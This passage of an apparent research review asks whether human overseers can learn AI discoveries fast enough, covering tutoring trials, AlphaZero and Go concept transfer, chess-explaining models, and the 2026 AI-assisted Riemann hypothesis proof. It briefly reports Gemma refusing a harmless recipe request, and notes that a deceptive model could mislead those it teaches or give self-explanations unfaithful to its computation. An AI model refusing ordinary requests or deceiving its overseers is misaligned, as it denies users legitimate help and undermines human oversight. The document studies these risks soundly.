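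The Turkish trial gives the best evidence that easy answers can replace effort. Both AI groups used GPT-4, but only the group with unrestricted access did worse on the exam. Maryland students' requests fit this explanation, but too few students used the assistant for such requests to account for the fall in grades. Low use and answer-seeking can also occur together, as when a student ignores the tutor until the night before a deadline and then asks it for the solution.

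### Which of these problems overseers would have

Unlike these pupils, people who oversee AI professionally have chosen the work, know a lot about the subject and have colleagues who expect a decision from them. An engineer reviewing an AI's design is therefore less likely than a middle-school pupil to ignore an explanation out of boredom. In this respect the engineer resembles the paid volunteers in *StudentBench*, whose AI tutors did nearly as well as human ones.

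A professional duty to review the work may still not be enough. If a reviewer's employer counts how many designs she reviews, she has a reason to finish quickly and little reason to keep questioning the AI until she understands. This would repeat the pattern in Tennessee, where pupils did the required practice and skipped the optional conversation.

Relying on easy answers instead of making an effort seems the most serious risk for overseers, because people don't have to be lazy or young to do it. Suppose the engineer has 20 AI-written safety reports to assess in a week. She could ask the AI to summarise each one and tell her whether its conclusion is sound. She would work faster and, as long as the AI was right, probably better, much as the Turkish students scored higher in practice. The equivalent of their exam would come when the AI was wrong and she had to notice the error herself. Unlike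 a school, her employer might never test whether she can spot such errors.

As a precaution based on the mastery rule, the engineer could be required to predict what the proposed safety measure would do in a new case, without the AI's help, before approving a report. This would show whether she had understood the report or merely accepted its conclusion. It would also take time, and the NUMI pupils got through fewer questions when they had AI help. Careful learning could therefore make review fall further behind discovery.

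Khan Academy marked each exercise, so these pupils could see their mistakes straight away, but they still seldom asked for help. Overseers also lack that immediate feedback, so an engineer who misunderstands an AI's report may get no sign that she needs help.

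## Experiments in teaching people what only the machine knew

When a machine discovers something new, there is no textbook on it and no record of pupils' mistakes to help a tutor, as there is for fractions. There may be no human word for it. The idea may exist only as a pattern of numbers inside a neural network, in which case someone has to find it before anyone can teach it.

Most experiments on this kind of teaching use games. Programs have played chess and Go far better than people for years, and another program can check whether a player has improved. Mathematicians trying to read an AI's proof seldom have such an easy way to check that they have understood it.

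### Finding a new idea in AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts nevertheless appear in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

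AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and picking the line of play it rates highest. Each position along a line produces a pattern of activity in the network, which is a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a list of weights that would separate them:

score = (weight 1 × activity 1) + (weight 2 × activity 2) + …

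The weights had to give the chosen line a higher score than the worse lines at every step, or a lower score if the concept was something a good plan avoids. Among the lists of weights that met this condition, the researchers chose the one with the smallest weights in total, which sets most of them to zero and removes irrelevant information. The remaining weights represent one candidate concept. It has no name, but the researchers can find other positions where the same weights separate good play from bad, and use those positions as examples of the concept.

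They then tested whether each candidate could be taught to another program. The pupil was a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Pupils trained this way improved more than pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

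To check for novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both stages, so the experiment is weak evidence of how teachable AlphaZero's ideas are in general.

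One surviving concept shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king enough that White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. Another example of the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads to a surprising pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be obvious what the two examples have in common.

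### Four grandmasters before and after

The human pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

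| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues give the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.) Together, the grandmasters improved from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

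That is encouraging, but the numbers are very small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved the average) of 0.12. But if each concept counts once, the scores give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is considerably less certain than it looks.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange answers, and looked harder for strange moves the second time. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with elite players, who look for unusual moves all the time, but they can't rule it out. To test this, a second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The researchers made this sort of comparison when teaching machines but not when teaching humans,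 and they describe the human study as a proof of concept.

Even if the gains are real, AlphaZero did little teaching. The researchers chose the examples, and the only model of the learner was the weaker version of AlphaZero, which contains no information about how grandmasters think. The grandmasters had to work out the ideas for themselves from a handful of positions. Few pupils in any subject could do that, and Schut and colleagues suggest that less expert players may need a different kind of lesson.

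### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Players learn as children to play a move called a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, and AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous because it was a shoulder hit on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team, who says that players now consider this reasonable and also study the corner openings that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, worked out for itself.

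Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how professional play changed. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 with KataGo, another superhuman program, and rated each move as follows:

quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would have given a 60% chance of winning and the player's gave 57%, the player's move scores 97. The average quality of moves changed fairly little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when superhuman programs appeared.

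Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game, and the new moves they tried got better. Before the programs, the first move to depart from a familiar sequence was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap. One point is a small difference, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so small mistakes add up.

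Shin and colleagues found signs that the professionals had done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 almost every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

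So the players could apply what they had learned in new situations, which is one part of understanding. The data can't show whether they could explain it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) says that the general concept behind AlphaGo's 37th move "is yet to be understood", nine years after players started to learn from it. People may be able to absorb a machine's idea as good intuition without ever being able to put it into words. That would be fine for winning at Go, but an overseer usually has to give reasons for a decision.

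There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in the game could have contributed to the improvement. KataGo may also give higher ratings to moves in the style of the programs the players studied. But a sudden rise after six flat decades is hard to explain without AI. Experts seem to be able to learn a great deal from a machine that wasn't built to teach if they can study its play for years, but an overseer who must make a decision within days doesn't have that time.

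### Passing on a machine's discovery

A discovery also has to survive being passed from person to person, because an expert who understands it may leave or forget it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* with 1,155 people and a simple game. A player makes ten moves through a network of nodes, gaining or losing points with each move.

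Most people take the largest gain available at each of the ten steps, which earns at most 2,000 points (10 × 200). A better strategy is to accept three early losses of 50 to reach connections worth 400, which earns up to 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50). A learning program found this strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. Only one of the 600 people who played in all-human groups found it.

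The researchers arranged players into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were programs. Everyone in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They watched and copied that player's moves, then tried alone. They knew some players might be programs but not which ones.

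In all 15 groups with programs, at least one person in the next generation learned the strategy, and in nine groups it survived to the last generation. Each network was new to the player, so nobody could succeed just by repeating a sequence of moves. When asked to describe their approach, roughly 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation of these groups wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. In the all-human groups, almost nobody did, apart from those who had learned from the one discoverer. This is better evidence of understanding than the Go data, because people put the idea into words.

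But the idea can be stated in one sentence, and Brinkmann and colleagues had to search for a task where the experiment would work. In pilot studies, people found the simpler strategies without help from a machine, and couldn't learn or pass on those that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The evolutionary model of teaching similarly predicts teaching only for skills that are neither too easy nor too hard. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that deliberate teaching could help people keep a wider range of machine discoveries. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as an example of a system whose knowledge has not yet become human intuition.

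The scores also made it obvious whom to learn from, and 87% of players chose the highest scorer available. An engineer comparing two AI systems' accounts of a safety measure has no such score, so she may have to understand both accounts before she can tell which is better.

### Could models teach their own ideas?

In these studies people learned by watching what a machine did. Language models can also hold a conversation, which might let them find out what a person already knows. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability to help people understand AI. Interpretability research usually examines a model from the outside, for example by looking for meaningful patterns in its network. In agentic interpretability, the model helps over several turns of conversation by tracking what the person understands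 and choosing its explanations accordingly.

Kim and colleagues describe an untested proposal for a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduce a new concept under the name "super_chess_37", and set puzzles at the edge of the player's ability. The player could ask questions. This would be tutoring in the full sense, with the model of the learner that the grandmaster study lacked.

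This kind of teaching also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say that methods which inspect a model directly may suit high-stakes safety work better, because a deceptive model could mislead the person it is meant to teach. They also suggest questioning a model while altering parts of its network, because a lying model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see. Deception is less of a danger when people can check the lesson independently, as a chess player can by testing an idea against another engine.

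Such teaching would be difficult to evaluate because every conversation goes differently. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same problem and warns that a model's fluent account of its reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. A pupil could then learn something true and useful about chess but be wrong about why the model plays as it does. An overseer deciding whether to trust the model would need to understand both the chess and the model's reasons for its moves.

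### New words for a machine's concepts

A model might also use a concept that no existing word describes. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play.

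Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should invent words for such concepts. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word. In one demonstration, they had Google's Gemma model write several responses to each of many requests and score them. They then trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so that the word came to stand for Gemma's own concept of "good".

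People can try to learn what the word means by using it. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense. When asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused to give a recipe, apparently because it tends to score refusals low. The effect on its scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 respectively.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words might work as well as a new word, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". A short word is also easier to combine with others, as in "houseboat". But they acknowledge that having a word for a concept is different from understanding it. They tested whether the new words changed Gemma's responses, not whether people learned anything from them. The grandmasters improved without a new word, which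 suggests that one may not be necessary at first.

### Language models that explain chess

Two chess studies from October 2026 show how far current models have come in putting a machine's ideas into ordinary language. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to the network of a strong chess engine. They trained the combined system, QUEEN, to answer questions about positions and then to explain its moves. To improve an explanation, QUEEN analysed the positions that would follow its best candidate moves and combined the results into an account of why one move was better. The researchers then trained it on these accounts.

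After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster and far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071. Its explanations therefore come from a model that can usually find the right move, unlike earlier language models. But grandmasters already play at about this level, so QUEEN may have little new to teach them. Bhaskar and colleagues judged its explanations by its playing strength, its accuracy on puzzles and the assessments of other language models. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) objects that a language model used as a judge may share the chess weaknesses of the model it judges.

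Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested explanations without relying on a judge's opinion. They showed language models positions that followed a good move and positions that followed a weaker one, and asked for general features that distinguished the two groups. They then checked each feature on new positions, including near misses in which the player had started well but later lost the advantage. If the feature offered to explain the good move is a Black pawn on a certain square, and the pawn is still there in the near misses, the feature is irrelevant.

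The score for each explanation was its accuracy on the type of position it handled worst. This is harsh, since an explanation that fails on every near miss gets zero even if it is right everywhere else. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged only 3.1%, the lowest of eight models. But its score rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight, when Press and Golubev had it first build a collection of features and test them on 200,000 positions. The model could find useful concepts but did not do so when simply asked to explain. Language models tutoring schoolchildren had a similar fault, and they too did better with more guidance.

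Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations produced with and without this method. They preferred the ones produced with it 59.9% of the time, but the 95% interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance.

### Do explanations help people?

Some researchers who have tested interpretability methods on people are discouraged. After studying whether the methods help people work better with AI, Eric Chu concluded in *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors* that "they aren't very useful", though his short post gives no figures. He treats teaching as a separate use of explanations, for tasks where AI is better than people. At the time he had trouble finding suitable tasks outside games such as chess, but there are many more now.

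*When more precision is worse* (2026) gives a more specific reason for doubt. Participants saw explanations of which concepts an image-recognition system had used, but they didn't seem to care whether it had taken the background of a scene into account, though this can affect how reliable it is in new settings. So an explanation can contain the information an overseer needs without leading her to the right conclusion.

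Few if any experiments published in 2026 measure how much experts learn from the most capable AI models. The titled players in Press and Golubev's study said which explanations they preferred, but nobody tested whether their chess improved. In *StudentBench*, experts' preferences poorly predicted how much students learned, so the players' preferences aren't enough to establish whether the explanations improved their chess.

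A suitable experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Researchers could recruit a hundred strong club players and randomly assign half of them to discuss one of AlphaZero's concepts with a language model, while the other half spent the same time discussing an unrelated concept. Everyone would then try to solve new puzzles alone, once that day and again a month later, and explain their answers. If the first group solved more puzzles but couldn't say why their moves worked, the model would have improved their chess without giving them the kind of understanding overseers need.

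## AI proofs in 2026 and the mathematicians who try to read them

In 2026 AI gave mathematicians, as well as game players, many new ideas to understand. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) mentions both results and reports that mathematicians were enthusiastic at first but have become cautious. OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

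### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Levent Alpöge's proof also covers the related Dirichlet L-functions.

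He released a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, puts the archive at 17,374,215 lines. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments.

Alpöge also used Claude to draft a version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He withheld it, calling it a "massive, unreadable travesty of 'slop'", according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). He acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So even the person closest to the work could not follow all of it, and Claude's first attempt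 to write it out for people had failed.

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof. The communities ended their statement by saying they look forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

### What the argument does

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three steps:

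1. Arithmetic puts a ceiling on a certain running total over the primes. Over long ranges of x, the total stays below roughly x^0.5.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the total through that ceiling. For example, a zero with real part 0.7 would cause swings of roughly x^0.7. When x is a million, x^0.5 is 1,000 and x^0.7 is about 16,000.
3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

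A reader can follow this outline and still be unable to judge the proof, because nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. That step uses theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining them, with the number of lifts roughly equal to the square root of the length of the sum they were meant to control. A sum over numbers up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts in a row. Alpöge expected this idea to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

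### How the proof shrank

Volunteers began trying to shorten the archive almost immediately. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report on a Chinese technology site. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established theories that Lean's library lacked. Deleting everything that the final theorems don't use would save only about 8%, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

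On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite he had produced with colleagues and Claude. One edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and another, with documentation for human readers, has about 300,000. Sernau said he had replaced each definition with its full contents to get one long proof, looked for simplifications, and then restored the definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and the documentation.

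Reports of the proof's length vary partly because people count different things. Fukui's count of 112,827 lines for the shorter edition includes comments and blank lines. By either count, the proof became more than 100 times shorter in five days.

Written accounts appeared just as fast. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had a 164-page guide ready the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that, both written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves out the key arithmetic bound. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu,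 2026) follows Sernau's shorter version and sets out the entire argument in more than 550 pages, using only published results and none of the Lean code.

| Date (2026) | Version | Length | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean archive | 17.4 million lines | Any explanation |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | Proofs of thirteen hypotheses |
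| 25 November | Sernau's Lean code, documented edition | About 300,000 lines of code | An accompanying paper |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean code, short edition | About 76,000 lines of code | An accompanying paper |
| Late November | Liu's written proof | More than 550 pages | Time to read it |
| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | Short | The key arithmetic bound |

Rubinstein's guide and Holtz's derivation both stop before the arithmetic, the part that Claude's new idea made possible. People could quickly explain the part that resembled mathematics they already knew. Liu's account covers the arithmetic, but specialists have had less than two weeks to read it.

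### The problem, the author or the system?

The proof's length seems to come partly from the problem itself, partly from the author's choices and partly from the system that wrote it.

The method behind this proof draws on much of modern number theory, so even Liu, who could cite published results instead of proving them again, needed hundreds of pages. A five-page paper signed by Claude settled the invariant subspace problem on 2 December, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must leave some smaller space in place, the way stretching a rubber sheet in one direction leaves a line drawn in that direction covering itself. Claude's paper constructs a transformation that does not. One counterexample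 is enough to answer the question, so the paper could be short although the problem was decades old.

But the length of a Lean proof is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Fukui notes that in September 2026 Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and more than 13 million lines. Number theorists have understood the theorem's proof since the 1990s, when it was published in two papers that filled a single journal issue. The formal version is nearly as long as that of the Riemann hypothesis, a proof nobody had understood. Much of the length of both probably comes from background theory that Lean's library lacked.

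Alpöge also chose to release his proof before there was a readable account of it. Anthropic had handled an earlier result differently. In August, Claude found a proof that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros are on the line and do not coincide with one another. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied the work. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a slightly stronger result by Knausgård from October, so other mathematicians could evidently build on the August paper within weeks. But the August result was much smaller than Alpöge's, and those mathematicians may also have had AI help.

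OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used throughout computing, also spread quickly. OpenAI published it in October, and outside researchers have since proved the result themselves, as Maier reports in a later article, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). With this method, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. Proving a result again is better evidence of understanding than rerunning a checker, unless the researchers had an AI write the new proof.

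The system's habits also mattered, since Claude wrote a far shorter proof when Sernau asked for one. *Par for the Proof* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. An AI agent repeatedly rewrote a Lean proof, keeping each new version only if it compiled and scored better. This shortened the proofs by 80.5% on average, for less than $3 each. But according to the paper, shortening them further would probably require building them differently from the start.

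This fits the idea that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick. A program can count a proof's lines but can't check whether a number theorist has understood it.

### Measuring how AI builds a proof

Several researchers have measured how AI-written Lean differs from Lean written by people, and most of their measures concern reuse. Suppose a proof needs the fact that the product of two odd numbers is odd. An author can state this as a separate lemma, a small named result that any later proof can cite. If she proves it inside the longer proof instead, it is an inline claim, and the next author who needs it must prove it again.

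Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, counted inline claims in four AI-generated libraries and three human-written ones, including Mathlib.

| Measure | Human-written libraries | AI-generated libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Length of the median proof, in words and symbols of code | 10 to 17 | 22 to 49 |
| Results marked private, so that no other file can use them | 1% to 4% | 14% to 37% |

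Part of the difference comes from what the code is for. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, about as many as the tidiest AI libraries. Someone proving a single theorem has little reason to prepare lemmas for others. But only 3.3% of the archive's results are marked private, so purpose doesn't explain the habit of marking results private. Mathlib has also had years of tidying. Asher and Pellegrino left out projects aimed at a single theorem, so their figures don't cover the Riemann proof.

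Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, looked at repetition inside proofs. Suppose a proof needs the same ten-line argument in four places. Writing it out each time takes 40 lines. Proving it once as a lemma and citing it with one line in each place takes 14, which saves 26. If the proof's author proves the lemma but cites it in only two places, and writes the argument out in the other two, the proof has 32 lines. That saves 8 lines, or 31% of the possible 26.

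Aryal found the same figure for 96 of OpenAI's projects, counting logical steps instead of lines. Mathlib achieved 73% of the possible saving. Some of the gap comes from commands that make Lean search for the steps itself, which often produce long-winded results. Among proofs that used none of these commands, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib. Also, 40% of OpenAI's proofs would have been shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

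A third measure, compression debt, is the extent to which an author writes a proof out in full instead of dividing it into named lemmas. A 100-line proof written as a single block has more debt than one of the same length divided into ten short lemmas, because later authors can't cite the block's steps separately. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), a news item written by an AI model, summarises a study that compared 192 main theorems from OpenAI's agents with those from 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long.

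The study also found that both people and AI agents are less likely to build on a theorem with more debt. Among theorems of the same length, the agents chose ones with about as much debt as those people chose. So AI agents seem to prefer the same kind of proof as human readers when they use other people's work, but they don't write that kind themselves. Little of the link between debt and use can come from people tidying up the theorems they use most, because several years of maintenance shortened human proofs by only a few per cent.

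AI-written proofs also differ from human ones when the mathematics is elementary. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* had models prove the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier results they cited. The models' proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones. Asher and Pellegrino mention a finding that models working on Euclid go back to definitions and postulates far more often than people do, so their proofs may spell out steps the reader already knows.

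None of these studies tested whether anyone understood the proofs. A reader could learn much more from a long proof with a good introduction than from an elegantly compressed one. The measures do show that AI-written proofs are harder to reuse, which is part of what mathematicians complain about.

### Do these proofs give people any insight?

Some mathematicians and computer scientists think releasing such proofs does harm. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution". In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem only after others have read it, criticised it, generalised it and used it. This takes scarce human attention, which DeMillo and Lipton think large numbers of unreadable proofs will use up. Fukui replies that they were right to call acceptance a social process but wrong about where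 it would lead. Volunteers did establish that the Riemann proof was correct, but by running checkers.

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) gives a more practical reason to care about understanding. Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't rely on asking for mathematical answers without the reasons. An engineer overseeing an AI could face the same difficulty. She might ask whether a safety measure works under normal use and get a correct answer, when the danger lies in a condition she doesn't know enough to ask about.

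Readable text does not always solve the problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came with both a written proof and a Lean proof, and Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the two do not correspond. A mathematician who studied the written proof would therefore learn an argument that Lean had not checked. An overseer could make the same mistake if an AI gave her a clear explanation of its design and a valid certificate for a different argument.

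Other mathematicians expect explanations to follow. Alpöge predicted that his proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and he was right about the code. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Both predictions could be right, because a proof of 76,000 lines can still be very hard to understand. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that mathematicians can learn from research on how programmers understand code. Letovsky studied this in the 1980s by recording programmers as they thought aloud while maintaining software.

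András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He would not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Solving more problems makes good explanation more valuable, since there will be more to explain.

Several people report that AI already helps them understand mathematics. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, asks language models to explain unfamiliar topics, but says they still need considerable supervision. Idrissi has two or three other models look for mistakes in a promising argument, but still reads it critically because the models' errors are not independent. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI-written Lean to explore a proof's overall structure. About ten hours of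 classes taught Taylor enough to check later that AI had formalised research papers correctly. But Taylor thinks the deepest understanding comes from formalising a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard, which forces the author to find the best way to state and prove it.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who had never used Lean, found a gap in his own proof while formalising it with AI agents. The proof was meant to show that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal had declined it, and the reviewer suggested formalising it. The agents wrote most of the Lean code, but Fukui had to state the last step as a separate claim, and he then saw that his manuscript contained no proof of it. Formalising the proof showed him exactly where his understanding had failed, although the AI had not explained anything new.

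These are personal accounts from people who were keen to learn, so they are weaker evidence than a trial that measured learning. They also mostly concern mathematics that somebody already understood, where AI explanations seem useful, as they are in tutoring. The pseudonymous writer dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a productivity gain of about 50%, although AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. One reason the gain is not larger is that doing mathematics still includes understanding it.

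### A human proof that did not get across

People can also fail to explain their discoveries. In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about how addition and multiplication interact. He relied on a theory of his own, which he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory.

Six years later, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at one step, Corollary 3.12, and thought no small change could repair it. Mochizuki rejected their reading of his work. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He was the journal's chief editor, but a committee that excluded him made the decision. Fukui writes that the wider community still has not accepted the proof.

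If Mochizuki's proof is right, he has been unable to teach it to leading experts in his field, even though he has every capacity for teaching that evolution gave people. If it is wrong, he and his critics have still failed for years to reach a shared understanding of one step. Either way, having a human mind does not guarantee that an author can explain an unfamiliar theory, so the trouble with the Riemann proof is not by itself evidence that machines lack something people have. Experts who read Mochizuki's papers had to form new concepts before they could follow the argument, and formal models of teaching predict that teaching is hardest when learners have to do this.

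Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis now and learn the proof later, because the checkers have confirmed that the proof is correct. But Mochizuki's readers have to understand the disputed step before they can decide whether to believe the theorem.

AI can help with such disputes. On the same day that Alpöge's proof was posted, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which was written without AI and which Brian Conrad had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models, as Torres recounts. AI may still help readers find weak points in someone else's proof even if it can't explain its own discoveries clearly.

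### A video from the author

In response to AI, the theoretical computer science conference STOC requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules allow authors to use AI, but the committee wants to know whether a person understands the result, even if AI found it.

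A video is a better test of this than a signature on a paper, but an author could read out a script an AI wrote. She would find it harder to answer a reviewer's questions, or to say what would happen to the proof if one of its assumptions changed. By his own account, Alpöge could not have answered such questions about his entire proof on the day he released it.

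## Whether discovery can outrun explanation, and which oversight would suffer

Premise 5, that oversight will fall behind discovery, could be true even if AI became an excellent teacher, because people need time to learn from any teacher. Whether oversight falls behind depends on how many results AI produces in a year and how many of them people can understand in that time.

### Two rates

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. A field has 200 experts, and each can spend 500 hours a year studying new results, which makes 100,000 hours in all. Suppose a result counts as understood once five experts have each spent 200 hours on it, or 1,000 hours together. Then

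results understood per year = total study hours / hours per result = 100,000 / 1,000 = 100

If AI produces 1,000 results a year and experts learn only 100 of them, the backlog reaches 4,500 after five years. To keep up, each expert would have to learn a result in 20 hours instead of 200.

Now suppose an expert needs 200 hours with the best human teacher in the field. An AI that teaches equally well leaves the limit at 100 results a year. It could teach all 200 experts at once, which no person could do, and they could stop explaining results to one another, but each expert would still need 200 hours to learn.

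| Change to the model | Results understood in a year | Left over from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 |
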